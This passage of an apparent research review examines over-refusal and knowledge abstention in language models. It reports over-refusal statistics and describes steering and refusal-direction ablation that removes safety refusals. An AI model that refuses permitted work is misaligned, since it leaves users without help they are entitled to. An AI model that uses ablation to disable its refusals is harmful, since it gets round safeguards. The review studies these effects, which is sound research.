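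Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Refusal rates on the hard harmless prompts changed greatly between model generations. They fell from 96% for Llama 2 70B to 3% for Llama 3.1 70B, but rose from 10% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlation describes how developers had tuned their models up to then. It doesn't prove that a model must over-refuse to be safe.

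### How the training mix changes over-refusal

Bianchi and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 500 to 1,000 refusals made it substantially safer. But with 2,000 refusals, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

Models fine-tuned on refusals without ordinary examples soon refuse most benign prompts. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on about 12,000 Arabic prompts. When trained only on refusals, three models refused more than 80% of benign prompts by step 10, and the other two did by step 30. Such a model is useless for selective prediction because it declines nearly everything, whether or not it could answer correctly.

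Mixing in helpful examples restored some of the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. With the best mixtures Zbib and colleagues found, models refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of benign ones. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 70% to 92%, but refusals of benign prompts also rose, from 8% to 19%. Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, refused more harmful prompts, and its refusals of benign prompts fell from 29% to 14%. The best ratio of helpful examples to refusals differed between models. Training budgets were not fully equal across the runs, so the results don't isolate the effect of the ratio. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 89% of a checked sample.

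The wording of the refusals has its own effect. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each response to a harmful request into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains the danger. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary pairs and 256 safety pairs, varying only the form of the safety responses. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

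| Form of the safety responses | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| Refusal statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| Rationale, then refusal statement | 2% | 4% | 60% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% |

Removing the refusal statement from the training examples nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered, but slightly reduced safety. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both statements and rationales apologised and warned about harm, while the one trained on rationales alone explained how to do it.

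Part of the problem seems to be the repeated opening, regardless of its wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the model answered only 44% of the safe prompts. This fits the learning-dynamics account, because each response that begins with the same tokens raises the probability of those tokens.

Kim and Kim also added the refusal statement only to responses to requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. It stayed at 88% or above when they chose any of four other words. The result was less clear for "money" prompts, because compliance dropped whichever word they chose. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to refuse in response to a single word, whose presence doesn't indicate whether the model knows the answer.

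### Whether models can predict their own refusals

A model that has learned when to refuse might also be able to predict its own refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and on two paraphrases of each. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request. Gondil then gave it the same request in a new conversation and compared its response with the prediction.

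The analysis uses *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a general tendency to say yes. A *hit* is a refusal that the model predicted. A *false alarm* is a predicted refusal when the model in fact complied. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A model that guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is 0. A model with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.6, and so does a model with 99% hits and 41% false alarms. If half the requests lead to refusal, the first model's predictions are right 90% of the time and the second's 79%, because the second predicts refusal too readily.

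Overall d′ ranged from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 405B resembled the second model in the example. Its d′ was 3.29, but it predicted refusal so often that only 80% of its predictions were right, compared with 89% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 96%. It gave its highest confidence to 85% of its predictions, and 98% of those were right.

Gondil reports that d′ fell by 40–75% near the boundary, where a model refused some wordings of a request but not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 96% on requests it consistently answered and 66% on those it usually answered. The test's design causes some of this drop. Each request had three wordings, and in a typical boundary case one wording got a different response from the other two. A model that makes the same prediction for all three can then be right on only two. The size of the fall in d′ is also uncertain,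 because requests that a model consistently answers provide almost no refusals from which to calculate a hit rate.

Models do worse when they have to state a general rule. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policy on each of 45 categories of harm and then tested whether they followed it. Average consistency ranged from 25% for Llama 3.3 70B to 80% for o4-mini. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The questionnaire may have pushed models towards absolute rules. Mittal also counted requests blocked by the provider's content filter as refusals, which may have made some models look more consistent. But the contrast with Gondil's results makes sense if a model predicts a refusal by reacting to the particular request, without having a general policy it can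 describe.

Predicting refusals is also easier in one respect than predicting errors, because most of the evidence is in the request. Anyone can guess from the request for a burglary guide that a chatbot will decline it. The wording of a question about Christoph Schlingensief's occupation doesn't show whether a model can answer it. To decline that question at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of whether it has learned the fact, and safety examples don't train it to use one.

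The same measure can be applied to knowledge abstention. A hit is then a wrong answer that the model withholds, and a false alarm is a right answer that it withholds. If a is the model's accuracy when it answers everything, the covariance from the previous section is

Cov(C, A) = a(1 − a) × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Declining therefore makes the remaining answers more accurate exactly when this d′ is above zero. In the earlier example, the model that declined mostly when it would have been wrong withheld 160 of its 300 wrong answers and 40 of its 700 right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. A model could have a d′ of 3.5 for predicting its own refusals and still have a d′ of 0 for separating its wrong answers from its right ones by refusing.

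*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) offers weak evidence that the two skills are separate in practice. It tested models on questions about images, some of which didn't contain the answer. Instructions to decline when the evidence was insufficient, or to follow a general refusal policy, raised refusals by 18 to 45 percentage points. A safety instruction, which also told the models to answer benign requests normally, changed refusals by −2 to +13 points. The experiment varied prompts, not training, and even the larger increases don't show that the models got better at recognising which questions the image couldn't answer.

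## How a model tells that it does not know

Language models carry a signal of whether they can answer a question, and researchers can read it before the model writes anything. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022).

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes training a model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. For each question in the trivia set TriviaQA, the model wrote 30 answers, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". A small added output layer turned the model's internal state at the end of the question into a probability. Training on the mixed labels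 pushes that probability towards 20/30, or 67%, the share of the model's answers that were right.

P(IK) measures the chance of being right, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. If someone asks for a non-prime number between 1 and 100, a model that picks at random will be right about three-quarters of the time without knowing which numbers are prime. The difference doesn't matter for selective prediction, because Chow's rule needs only the chance of being right to determine whether the model should answer.

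P(IK) separated new trivia questions that the largest model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an *AUROC* of 0.86 (the ranking score from earlier, where 0.5 is guessing). When P(IK) was trained only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.62 for mathematics word problems. Its calibration transferred poorly to unfamiliar tasks, where P(IK) was mostly too low.

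The estimate also changed with information in the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only on questions without added context.

P(IK) could simply reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pre-training data, on questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right than on those only the other got right (46% against 41% for one model, 48% against 41% for the other). The estimate therefore contains some information about the particular model, but much of it probably reflects general difficulty. Training for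 P(IK) changed the whole model, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to make this estimate, but not that an ordinary chatbot uses one when it decides whether to answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for a signal that models have without such training. They studied Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then repeated the work on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

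At each token, a model's layers add to a long vector of numbers, the *residual stream*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites this vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼ(x) · dⱼ

Here b is a constant vector, dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary, and aⱼ(x) is its strength. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so each direction tends to be active on one recognisable kind of text. Researchers call such a direction a *feature*.

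Ferrando and colleagues first had to find out which names each model knew. They gave it statements to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between. For each feature, they then calculated a separation score at the last token of the name:

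separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

To find features that detect unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, which ruled out any that worked only for basketball players. The best features were in the middle layers. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often.

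Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by *steering* the chat version of the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs. They asked Gemma 2 2B about unknown players, films, cities and songs. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types. It also made the model refuse to give LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals only slightly, but in one example the model then gave a birth date of August 1, 1994 for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

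The autoencoders came from the base model, before any chat training, yet the same directions changed refusals in the chat model. Steering alone is limited evidence that the chat model normally relies on them, because the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream itself. A push that large may have effects that the signal never has in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also did the opposite and removed the unknown-name direction d from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

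W_new = W − W dᵀd

Refusals about unknown names then fell sharply. The results suggest that chat training connected refusal to a signal that pre-training had already produced. Google's training data for the Gemma 2 chat models included refusals meant to reduce hallucinations. These are a more likely source of the connection than safety refusals, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

The features also affect how a model recalls facts. Attention heads move information between tokens. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads carry facts about it, such as a film's director, from there to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found this route by copying internal states from a run with a known name into a run with an unknown one and measuring how far the prediction recovered. The later heads attended more to known names. Adding the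 unknown-name direction reduced that attention even when the model knew the name, and adding the known-name direction increased it. Training that shifted this signal could therefore change how accurately a model answers as well as how often it refuses.

Recognising a name is different from having the right answer. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that differed between right and wrong answers in an earlier Gemma chat model, excluding refusals. The best feature distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it was active on phrases such as "reasons unknown" and "under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general.

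### Refusal as the default

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how its features activate and suppress one another. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it has no record of him. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active whatever the user asks. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known names and known answers suppress it. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the known-name features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". In this account, the model declines unless it recognises a name or an answer, so it needs no special signal of ignorance to decline.

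The researchers' interventions mostly supported the account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, and weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make it refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The identified features are probably only part of the mechanism.

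The same circuit can explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name weakly activated the known-name and known-answer features, which suppressed the default refusal even though the model didn't know the answer. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model refuse.

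A model that declines when it does not recognise a name will usually have a positive covariance between answering and being right, since it tends to know more about names it recognises. It will still make errors about familiar people. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows how much familiarity and correctness can differ, using questions about Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, some of them invented. Brzezinka trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on the last token of each question. In Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it predicted which real entities the model would get right with an AUROC of only 0.76. Part of the 0.93 may come from how the names are spelled, since a classifier that saw only the spelling reached 0.79.

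### Signals that do not lead to abstention

Brzezinka compared the largest model from each of four families, all with 11 to 14 billion parameters. Real and invented names were distinguishable inside all four models, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. The other three gave 1,600 answers each and never refused, though one of them, Qwen3-14B, was mostly right about only 7 of 240 real entities.

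Gemma declined to answer 44% of the time when asked about real entities and 62% of the time when asked about invented ones. It declined more than half the time for real people but only 3% of the time for real cities, so its refusals seem to depend on a general caution about biographies as well as on the familiarity signal. Refusing also did not prevent most of its errors. It answered questions about 149 entities and was mostly right about 13 of them.

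Steering shows that familiarity can still control Gemma's refusals. In tests on groups of 42 athletes, Brzezinka pushed the model's internal state towards "unfamiliar" or "familiar". Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies for them. Random pushes of the same size only garbled the text. As with Gemma 2, this shows the effect of a strong push, but not how much the natural signal contributes to an ordinary refusal.

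Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examine how a model can carry the signal and still answer. They calculate a margin from the scores (*logits*) that a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

Δ = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. A model leans towards answering when the margin Δ is zero or more, and this matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable ones (11% to 41% across models).

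The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and other components, so Nguyen and colleagues could identify which ones mattered. They gave each component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. A median of 5% of components had a clear effect. Those that pushed the model towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Those that pushed it towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse its tendency to answer.

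Strengthening the late components is not enough to fix this. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified them up to threefold, the model wrongly answered 20% of the unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but wrongly declined 42% of the answerable ones, up from 32%. This is much like moving a cut-off along the same risk–coverage curve. A small classifier that used each component's contribution separately did better. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ, and wrongly declined only 13% of answerable questions. The separate contributions therefore contain information that the model loses when it adds them up. In all of these tests, the unanswerable questions were ones that nobody could answer from the information given, so the classifier may do less well at catching false answers to ordinary factual questions.

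Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems that were impossible to solve, for example because a key figure was missing. The models were prompted to reply "I don't know" to such problems, but did so on only 17% to 54% of them.

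The failures took two forms. In one, the model invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. In the other, it kept reasoning until it reached its 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information. The 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama invented an answer to 28% of the problems and reached the limit on 55%.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. In many, it could also explain what was wrong with the problem when asked. Both results may overstate what the model had recognised, because each interruption gave it another chance to abstain, and asking for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

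Probes give better evidence, since they don't prompt the model. Liu and colleagues trained them on internal states from solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and was above 80% for most models by the end. When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, the program inserted a warning that information might be missing, with a strict instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if so. The program also allowed the model to finish early.

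| Model | Unsolvable problems declined: before | After | Solvable problems answered correctly: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The forceful wording of the instruction must account for some of the increase in abstention. But abstention on unsolvable problems rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on solvable ones fell by at most 2.5 points, so the intervention mostly added refusals to problems that could not be solved.

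## Whether the two kinds of refusal share one internal mechanism

A model has to turn an internal signal that it doesn't know the answer into a refusal when it declines a question it can't answer. Safety tuning also trains it to refuse, often in the same words. If both kinds of refusal depend on one internal mechanism, safety tuning could make a model decline more of the questions it would get wrong, or simply more questions in general. Safety tuning could leave refusals due to lack of knowledge unchanged if the mechanisms are separate. Several studies from 2026 investigated this by examining the internals of open models, mostly with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and their main results conflict.

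### Refusal directions and steering

These studies build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Researchers record a model's internal state x at one layer near the end of each prompt, average it over a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

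The result is a *refusal direction*. Applying the same formula to questions a model can't answer and questions it can gives a knowledge direction. Any other difference between the two sets of prompts also affects r. For example, if the harmful prompts are all instructions and the harmless ones are all questions, r will partly represent the difference between instructions and questions.

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions a and b agree:

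cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Its square is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. That share is 56% for a cosine of 0.75, but less than 4% for a cosine of 0.19. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. *Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, a forum post about the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, treats cosines below about 0.05 as effectively random for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

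A cosine describes geometry, not behaviour, so researchers also steer models with these directions. With r̂ as the direction scaled to length 1, they can add m units of it or remove it:

adding: x′ = x + m · r̂

removing: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Arditi and colleagues removed the safety direction to test whether refusals depend on it, and added it to test whether it can produce them. The chat models they studied refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refused far fewer after the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Researchers can test whether knowledge abstention uses the same mechanism by removing the safety direction and checking whether the model still declines questions it can't answer.

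### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. The safety and knowledge directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.049 across layers, and it never exceeded 0.183. In the strongest setting, removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. Knowledge abstention rose from 82% to 88%, which could be due to chance.

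Removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect on abstention, although a probe could use the model's internal states to separate answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly. The direction may therefore reflect a difference between the two sets of questions without controlling whether the model abstains, which makes its low cosine similarity with the safety direction hard to interpret. The test that removes the safety direction doesn't have this problem, because it measures abstention directly and doesn't use the knowledge direction.

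Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that break a formal rule, such as asking for the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined but which models sometimes give as 0. They tested 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on impossible mathematics and programming questions, each paired with a possible one. A single direction separated the impossible questions from the possible ones before the model wrote anything, with an average AUROC of 0.939. This recognition direction had an average cosine of only 0.087 with the safety direction.

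Adding the recognition direction made Mistral-7B treat possible questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible ones it had previously flagged. At the best strengths, these effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of steering in random directions. The other three models that Du and Hu steered gave mixed results, and Qwen3-14B didn't respond reliably to steering in mathematics.

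The models hardly ever refused in the usual sense. In samples of 50 impossible questions, no unsteered reply consisted only of a refusal, and steering almost never added phrases such as "I cannot". Replies that addressed the problem were more likely to point out the error than to refuse. Du and Hu conclude that the models represent the impossibility, but that this representation doesn't activate the mechanism that produces safety refusals.

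*Abstention Geometry*, the forum post on Llama 3.1, reports a similar gap on questions with no knowable answer, such as predictions and matters of opinion. A probe separated these questions from answerable ones with 97.4% accuracy, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of them. It also abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, so whether it abstained had little to do with whether a question was answerable. A 3-billion-parameter model labeled the replies, and the post's author checked only 15 of the labels.

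### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Son and colleagues used 213 sets of four similarly worded prompts to make the two kinds of refusal as comparable as possible. In one set, the user asks how to find a phone number for a character in a novel, a neighbour, the Library of Congress, and the management office of the user's building. The first prompt is meant to call for knowledge abstention and the second for safety refusal. The last two are controls that a model should answer.

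The researchers subtracted each control from its counterpart and averaged the differences, which gave two directions with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. That range covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both as released and after further training on both kinds of refusal. In two newer models, the cosines were 0.72 and 0.78.

Son and colleagues also split each direction, taken to have length 1, into a shared part along the line midway between the two and a remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This is the same evidence as the cosine, c, because the length of the shared part is √((1 + c)/2). Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of length 0.71.

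In a separate test, a probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls was right 80% to 86% of the time on the knowledge prompts, where guessing would score 50%. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety prompts. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusal relies more heavily on the shared part. But the knowledge probe may also have learned an easier rule, such as detecting invented names. That would help it on knowledge prompts, where it was about 95% accurate, but would not help it recognise a request for a real neighbour's number.

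The two directions separated most clearly in the last layers. Son and colleagues projected them onto the model's vocabulary to see which words they made more likely. The shared part favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the directions linked "presently" and "based" to knowledge abstention, and "illegal" and "privacy" to safety refusal. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. Their steering experiments partly support this account, because adding either direction generally increased refusals of the control prompts, though much less in Gemma than in Llama. They added directions but did not remove any, so the experiments don't show that knowledge abstention depends on the shared part.

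Itai and colleagues added and subtracted directions, mainly in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They computed each direction from 64 pairs of prompts, like the ones about the two novels and the two tutorials. At the layers where steering worked best, the knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19. Even so, steering with either one changed both kinds of refusal, while random directions had no clear effect.

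Itai and colleagues asked the model who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it didn't recall such a character, and it gave no name. When they subtracted 16 units of the safety direction, which was meant to weaken safety refusals, the model hallucinated an actress named Emily Lacey. This is a single example, and the automatic judge in the wider tests recorded only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were right.

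Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 types of prompt that models should decline or tend to decline, including hate speech, help with crime, incomplete questions, requests beyond a model's abilities, and harmless requests that look dangerous. The directions for most pairs of types had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding almost any of the directions still increased refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmless and harmful prompts. The exception was the direction for incomplete questions in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which had almost no effect.

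The choice of direction mattered more for the wording of the refusal. A direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it isn't human, while one derived from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to all the types and other features specific to one or a few. None of their types isolates questions whose answers the model doesn't know, so the study gives only indirect evidence about abstaining for lack of knowledge.

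### Why the results differ

| Study | Prompts compared with safety refusals | Cosine | Main effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most | Removing the safety direction leaves knowledge abstention in place |
| Du and Hu | Impossible mathematics and code | 0.09 in a restricted space, 0.24 in the full space | Adding the recognition direction makes some models flag errors, but rarely refuse |
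| Itai and colleagues | Questions about invented people and things | 0.19 | Steering with the safety direction also changes knowledge abstention |
| Joad and colleagues | Incomplete, unsupported and other requests | Mostly 0.4–0.6 | Adding almost any direction raises all refusals |
| Son and colleagues | Requests about invented targets, worded like sensitive ones | 0.70–0.79 | Adding either direction raises refusals |

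The gap is probably due mainly to the prompts. Differences between models explain little of it, because Aaliyan reports a cosine of 0.123 for Gemma 2 9B and Son and colleagues report 0.711 for the same model. The choice of layer doesn't explain it either. Son and colleagues give the highest value across layers, but Aaliyan's highest value in Llama 3.1 was only 0.183.

Poorly matched prompts may hide a shared direction by adding irrelevant differences. Itai and colleagues found that directions from paired prompts steered the model more strongly than directions from separate collections of questions and instructions. But the two refusal directions from their matched pairs still had a cosine of 0.19, so careful pairing alone doesn't produce a high cosine. Their knowledge pairs come from trivia questions and their safety pairs from harmful instructions, so the two sets still differ in topic.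 Son and colleagues used the same template for both kinds of refusal, which removes that difference but can also give the two directions irrelevant features in common.

Their phone-number example contains one such feature. The knowledge control replaces a fictional character with the Library of Congress, and the safety control replaces a neighbour with a management office, so both directions include a change from a private individual to an institution. This may be common in the dataset, because the instructions for writing controls recommended public institutions for both kinds. Son and colleagues checked that the refused prompts were less similar to each other inside the model than the controls were. That check rules out the shared template as the sole cause, but it does not rule out a shared change in the type of target.

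The knowledge prompts also look sensitive. They include requests about personal data, forged documents, malware, weapons and toxic substances, and the knowledge version keeps the same kind of request but makes the target fictional or impossible to verify. A model might refuse to give a fictional character's phone number because it treats the request as a breach of privacy, as GPT-4 seems to have done with similar requests on XSTest. Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.76 when they repeated their analysis on 125 sets derived from XSTest, but XSTest's prompts look sensitive too.

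Son and colleagues' selection of prompt sets may raise the cosine further. They started with 269 clean sets and kept the 213 in which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Both directions therefore contain the difference between being about to refuse and being about to answer. Du and Hu's models mostly answered the impossible questions, so the recognition direction contains little of that difference.

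Du and Hu partly tested this explanation. They computed another direction from impossible questions alone, by comparing those where the model noticed a problem with those where it answered anyway. This direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with recognition but still only 0.08 with safety refusal. However, noticing a problem usually meant saying, for example, that a value was undefined, which is a correct answer rather than a refusal. Aaliyan's result is harder to explain by selection, because the model abstained on 82% of the knowledge questions and the cosine was still close to zero.

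The cosine also depends on the space in which researchers measure it. Du and Hu first found the 100 directions along which answerable questions varied most and removed them from the model's internal states, which made the recognition signal easier to read. Without this step, the average cosine with the safety direction was 0.240, and the highest was 0.781, as high as most of those in Son and colleagues' study. Du and Hu attribute the difference to topic, format and sentence structure, which both directions partly reflect. They may be right, but if answerable questions also vary in how close the model comes to declining them, the procedure would remove some of that variation too.

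The moderate cosines that Joad and colleagues report may come from how they calculated the directions. They computed most of them by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts, which makes the directions somewhat similar even if the types of refusal are unrelated. Suppose the averages for two types of refusal and for the harmless prompts differ from the overall mean by perpendicular vectors a, b and c of equal length. The two refusal directions are then a − c and b − c, and their cosine is 0.5. A cosine between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The steering results and the shared features are better evidence.

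Finally, the studies use different kinds of unanswerable questions, from undefined cotangents to invented film characters, and the kind can affect the results. When Itai and colleagues steered with a direction for ambiguous questions, knowledge abstention changed but safety refusal did not.

Models can also abstain because of a superficial cue. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 784 factual questions. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Directions derived from dates, invented names or impossible sums may all differ from the signal that would help a model withhold an ordinary wrong answer.

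A better comparison would use harmless knowledge questions that the models reliably decline, such as who wrote a novel that doesn't exist, and safety prompts with the same wording. If the cosine stayed near 0.75, sensitive-looking prompts could not explain Son and colleagues' result. None of these studies reports that comparison.

### What a low cosine leaves open

Two directions can have a low cosine and still control the same behaviour. Kazei found three directions for knowledge abstention in the same small Qwen model, using a probe, a sparse-autoencoder feature and direct optimisation. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16), yet steering along any of them made the model begin with a refusal on most questions where it had previously invented an answer. So a cosine of 0.19 between safety and knowledge directions doesn't establish that they belong to separate mechanisms.

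The difference of means can also be a poor estimate of the direction that distinguishes refusals. In Kazei's data, it was 63 degrees from the probe's direction, which better separated individual refusals from invented answers. The difference of means lay mostly along the axes on which the internal states varied most. Studies that compare two differences of means may therefore be measuring how their sets of prompts vary as much as how the model refuses.

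Safety refusal doesn't depend on a single direction either. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimising their effect on refusals. They found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in which each direction, and any positive mixture of them, controlled safety refusal. Two directions can therefore control the same behaviour even when the cosine between them is zero.

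They also found that perpendicular directions can affect each other. A model's layers transform its internal state nonlinearly, so a change along one direction in an early layer can cause a change along another in a later layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the other's presence unchanged at every layer. They found several safety refusal directions that came close to passing. None of the comparisons between safety and knowledge directions uses this test.

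A small overlap between the two directions can also matter when the intervention is large. If they had a cosine of 0.19 at the layer where Itai and colleagues changed the answer about Susie Trenton, subtracting 16 units of the safety direction also subtracted about 3 units of the knowledge direction. Their tests started at 2 units, and they saw noticeable effects even from small interventions. The invented actress may therefore be a side effect of a strong intervention rather than a sign that the model normally uses the safety direction when it declines such questions.

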